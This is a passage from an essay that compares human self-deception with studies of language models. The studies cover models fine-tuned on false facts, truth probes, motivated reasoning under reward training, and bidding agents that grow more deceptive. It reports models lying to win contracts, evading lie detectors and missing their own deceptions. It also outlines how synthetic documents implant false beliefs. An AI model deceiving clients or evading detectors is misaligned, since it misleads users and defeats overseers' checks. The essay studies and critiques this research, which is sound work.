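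Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment. Both increased as the training answers became more wrong, but the worse answers could have caused each increase separately. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to believe than "Madrid", but it is also what a joker or a saboteur would say, and training may have made the model write more like such a person on every subject. The researchers did find that activation patterns associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism grew stronger as the training answers got worse.

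That explanation resembles Daryl Bem's theory that people infer what they are like from what they say and do. It requires no tension between the true answer and the false one. Festinger's theory fits less well, because it predicts that people who feel dissonance will move their belief towards their statement, whereas the conflict remained in these models on the multiple-choice measure. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues make neither comparison.

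### One false fact taught in two ways

Developers are unlikely to train a useful model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update models with individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and her co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with 12 facts that the model firmly represented as true. They say they drew the facts from Wikipedia's current events. Several fit that description, such as the British vote to leave the European Union and Germany's legalisation of cannabis, but others, about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, do not.

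The researchers taught the false version of each fact in two ways. In one, they told a model to answer questions incorrectly, for example as if Britain had voted to remain in the EU, and never to admit that this was false. In the other, they described a world in which Britain had voted to remain, and its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They used these instructions only to generate the training answers and deleted them before fine-tuning, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers that assumed the same false fact.

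To measure how much of the original belief survived, they compared the probe's scores for true and false versions of the fact:

(average score of the true statements − average score of the false statements) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores for unrelated text. Suppose the true statements average 1.2, the false ones 0.4, and *s* is 0.4. The result is 2, so the model clearly favours the truth. If training changes the averages to 0.6 and 0.8, the result is −0.5, and the false version has overtaken the true one.

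All the trained models asserted the false fact, but they differed in how much they still favoured the truth internally. Among those trained on answers from the instructed liar, models that favoured the truth more were also more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than this pattern predicted. Training on answers written from within the coherent story usually pushed the measure of internal preference for the truth below zero. It also caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts, and on the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two methods tied on one of the two sets of test questions. The difference between the methods was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost vanished for some of the news items. For ordinary updates about recent events, the way developers present the fact may therefore matter less than the overall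 result suggests.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the experiment on wrong answers, where the probe had the most trouble separating truth from falsehood in the most misaligned models. Here, the probe still separated the two well in the most misaligned models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute both results to internal inconsistency, but they find it in the multiple-choice answers in one case and in the probe scores in the other. A theory based on how much a model still believes the truth should predict that misalignment varies with the same measure in the same direction in both experiments. The results might differ because one experiment changed thousands of answers and the other a single fact, but nobody has tested this.

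If the result for single facts holds up, it roughly parallels the idea that people deceive themselves to keep a clear conscience. McKay and colleagues proposed that people learn what they are like partly from their own statements. A seller who knows that her figure is false learns that she is a cheat, but if she has convinced herself it is true, she can go on thinking of herself as honest. Similarly, training a model on an instructed liar's answers might make it more like a liar, while training it on a believer's answers might make it more like someone who is honest but mistaken.

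This interpretation assumes that the two kinds of answer contain signs of whether their author was lying. Their wording did differ. A simple program that counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time when it had been given other answers about the same facts. For facts not covered in those answers, it was right only 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The model may have picked up subtler differences, but the experiment does not identify them.

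### When the false claim displaces the true one

The coherent stories worked on the same principle as an earlier method. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested that method in more depth in *Believe It or Not* to find out whether training can make a model treat a falsehood as real knowledge. One of the 24 false claims they used was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model wrote tens of thousands of documents set in a world where the claim was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

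The trained model used the claim without prompting. It relied on 450°F when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the claim could influence its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. It also stood by most claims under pressure. When Slocum and colleagues told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, it accepted the claims only slightly less. Another model then pointed out contradictions over four rounds of debate, usually without success. When the researchers put a persuasive case for the claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged.

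Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Similarly, the saleswoman quotes 90% at the counter but 60% when she rereads the report. Chan and Rowbottom's proposal that a self-deceiver's confidence varies with the situation would fit both cases.

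For most other claims, a standard truth probe scored the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The false belief seems to have replaced the true one, as the biased-processing view allows, rather than hidden it. If the same happened to the saleswoman, she would no longer have the 60% figure in mind, and neither money nor privacy would help her recover it.

But the model acquired this belief from documents that presented the claim as fact, not by lying. It is more like a new seller who studies the shop's brochures than the saleswoman who wrote them. The result matters for liars mainly when they encounter their own words again with no sign that they were false, as Ike did when he read his diary. If the shop published its model's sales talk as product guides and trained the next model on them, the false figure could displace the true one without any model trying to believe it.

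True statements in the same training data offer some protection. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four small Qwen models on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the correct answer and others a plausible false one, such as calling the rubber object in hockey a ball instead of a puck. The researchers measured belief as

log *p*(correct answer) − log *p*(false answer),

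where *p* is the probability the model gives to each. If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.5 and "ball" 0.1, the difference is log 5, or about 1.6. A negative number means that it prefers the false answer.

When a tenth of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when nine tenths or more were. (The abstract gives more than 55% from one half upwards, which the detailed results contradict.) Even when half the texts were false, then, the models gave the false answer less than half the time, presumably because they had already learned the correct one. A seller who rereads the report every week is protected in a similar way. The shift towards false answers also tended to come suddenly, after a long period in which more false texts had made little difference.

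Churina and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, the finding that people judge a statement to be truer after hearing it repeatedly, sometimes even if they know better. They offer the comparison only as motivation. It is a loose one, because people hear a statement and later judge it, whereas training directly makes the false words more probable. It is to be expected that a model then gives them more often. The false answers also appeared in several question formats, and correct answers became rarer in Russian although the training was in English. These results are better evidence of a change in belief, but in Russian the models gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

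In one of their tests, copying activations from an unaltered version of the model into the altered one restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 57% of cases. The altered model could therefore still use the truth when it was supplied. The test doesn't establish whether the altered model had kept any of the truth itself, because the correct information came from the unaltered model.

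### What a truth probe can miss

Much of this evidence depends on truth probes, which can mislead in several ways. A probe trained on simple statements may detect something that usually accompanies truth in them, such as how likely a statement is to appear in ordinary text. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. A false nineteenth-century theory of light, for example, could score as true because it sounds like something from a textbook.

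Training can also change the pattern that a probe detects. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment and character training both changed the direction in the activations that best separated true from false, so they built a new probe for each trained model. The choice of probe sometimes affected the results. After character training, the model denied modern facts more often than before. With the new probes, it also seemed to doubt modern facts that the character would have rejected, but the original probe did not show this.

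A more demanding test is to search for any pattern that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues did this with a smaller Llama model, they could still pick out most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones. They warn that this does not mean the model disbelieves the claims they picked out. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the model may have stored that difference along with the claim. The same caution applies to the skin responses in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiments, because a person's body can react to something unusual without the person holding a belief about whether it is true.

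Probes can also give the same reading for beliefs that behave very differently. In the same study by Slocum and colleagues, a persuasive case in the instructions reversed the standard probe's scores for most claims, much as training on documents did, but only the trained model usually held on to its claims when challenged. A blog post, *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing a believer. Sturgeon and colleagues did find clear differences between role-play and other training, but someone who shares the post's doubts could reply that a more deeply changed model is only playing the role more thoroughly.

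Researchers also need to compare training on falsehoods with training on other material. Another post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, reports that small Llama models became worse at separating true statements from false ones in general. On a scale where perfect separation is 1, the larger model scored 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards, depending on which of three false facts it was taught. Training on flight-booking conversations left the score at 0.88, but training on mathematical problems lowered it to 0.75, almost as much as the false facts did on average. An unfamiliar subject or style may therefore be enough to cause the decline.

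### Reasons that follow the answer

Like human liars, a model trained on false answers can produce reasons for them. Early in training, the models that Churina and colleagues studied gave fluent explanations for their new answers, such as that helium has four protons (it has two). Later, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition. The saleswoman might similarly keep saying 90% after forgetting how she used to justify it, although a person who had forgotten her reasons would be very unlikely to start repeating herself as the models did.

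In reward training, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. This can make rationalisation more common. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a model's written reasoning increasingly twisted its instructions to justify the behaviour it had been rewarded for. They call this motivated reasoning and cite Kunda's definition. It most resembles human motivated reasoning in starting from the preferred answer and working back to reasons for it.

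Howe and Carroll's finding does not show that the model's reasons limited its answers, as Kunda thought people's reasons do. The growing rationalisation also does not show what the model represented as true, since a liar, a sincere believer and a model acting on reflex could all produce the same argument.

Reward can also weaken the link between what a model says and what it represents as true, without reversing its statements or its representations. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth. It reports that training on human ratings made models markedly more indifferent to truth. David Dunning suggested that people, too, might deceive better by not caring about the truth than by deceiving themselves. A shop that rewarded its model for every sale might therefore end up with one that says whatever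 sells but still correctly calculates how many filters a household needs.

### Training pressure and natural selection

Reward training resembles natural selection in that successful behaviour becomes more common without anyone having to intend the result. None of these studies tests Trivers's theory on models, so the idea that reward training will produce self-deception for the reasons he gave is an interpretation, and it depends on what the training rewards.

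Trivers argues that believing a lie helps the liar mainly because listeners catch self-deceivers less often than knowing liars. Suppose the shop rewards its model only for sales. Customers see only text, with no nervous face to give a lie away, and the sentence "The filter removes 90%" is the same whether or not the model represents it as true. They will therefore catch a model that believes the claim just as often as one that is lying, so the reward does not favour believing it. This is Pinker's point that selection can act only on behaviour. A false belief might still arise as a side effect, for example because it made persuasive arguments easier to write, as Mercier's theory would suggest.

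A person who believes a false figure may also end up with a bad filter at home, whereas training penalizes a model's false belief only if it includes tasks that the belief would spoil, such as calculating how many filters a household needs. Developers could therefore remove this penalty by accident if they trained the model only on sales. If the training also included many calculations based on the true figure, it would favour a model that used 60% in calculations and told customers 90%. That would be the division of labour Pinker described, although such a model need not be unaware of anything.

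Training also differs from natural selection in how it produces change. Natural selection acts over generations on inherited variations that arise by chance. Training usually calculates which small changes to a single model's weights will improve its score and applies them, so it can alter the model within hours. Developers choose the score and can revise it. Training has no equivalent of survival or offspring unless developers keep some models and discard others.

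The closest counterpart to Trivers's watchful listener is a lie detector that examines a model's activations as well as its words. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that training with lie detectors can make models honest or lead them to evade the detector. Evasion would resemble self-deception in Trivers's sense only if it succeeded because the model had come to represent its false claims as true.

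Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the evolutionary comparison explicit in *Evolving Deception*. They had agents based on six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had information about its true abilities and costs, but the client saw only what the agents said. After a round of bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy. Agents free to choose any strategy became more deceptive and won more often. For example, GPT-5's share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%, and its share of wins rose from 6% to 48%.

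The researchers also asked the agents to identify their own deceptions and compared the answers with the judgement of another model that knew the facts. The agents recognised all of their deceptions when they chose their strategies freely or were steered towards honesty. When steered towards deception, Gemini recognised 67% of its deceptions and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues interpret the missed cases as rationalisation that can grow into self-deception.

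A simpler explanation is that an agent steered to deceive also deceived the researchers about what it had done, or considered an exaggeration fair salesmanship. The pattern also does not fit Trivers's theory well. Competition alone made agents more deceptive without making them any worse at recognising their deception, and no client could inspect them for signs of lying. The word "evolution" also overstates the process, since each agent revised its strategy only once. The revisions changed written instructions, not the model's weights, so they could not have altered its lasting knowledge. If an agent did stop recognising its own lies, the text in its context was the cause, and the same model would have recognised them again with its old instructions.
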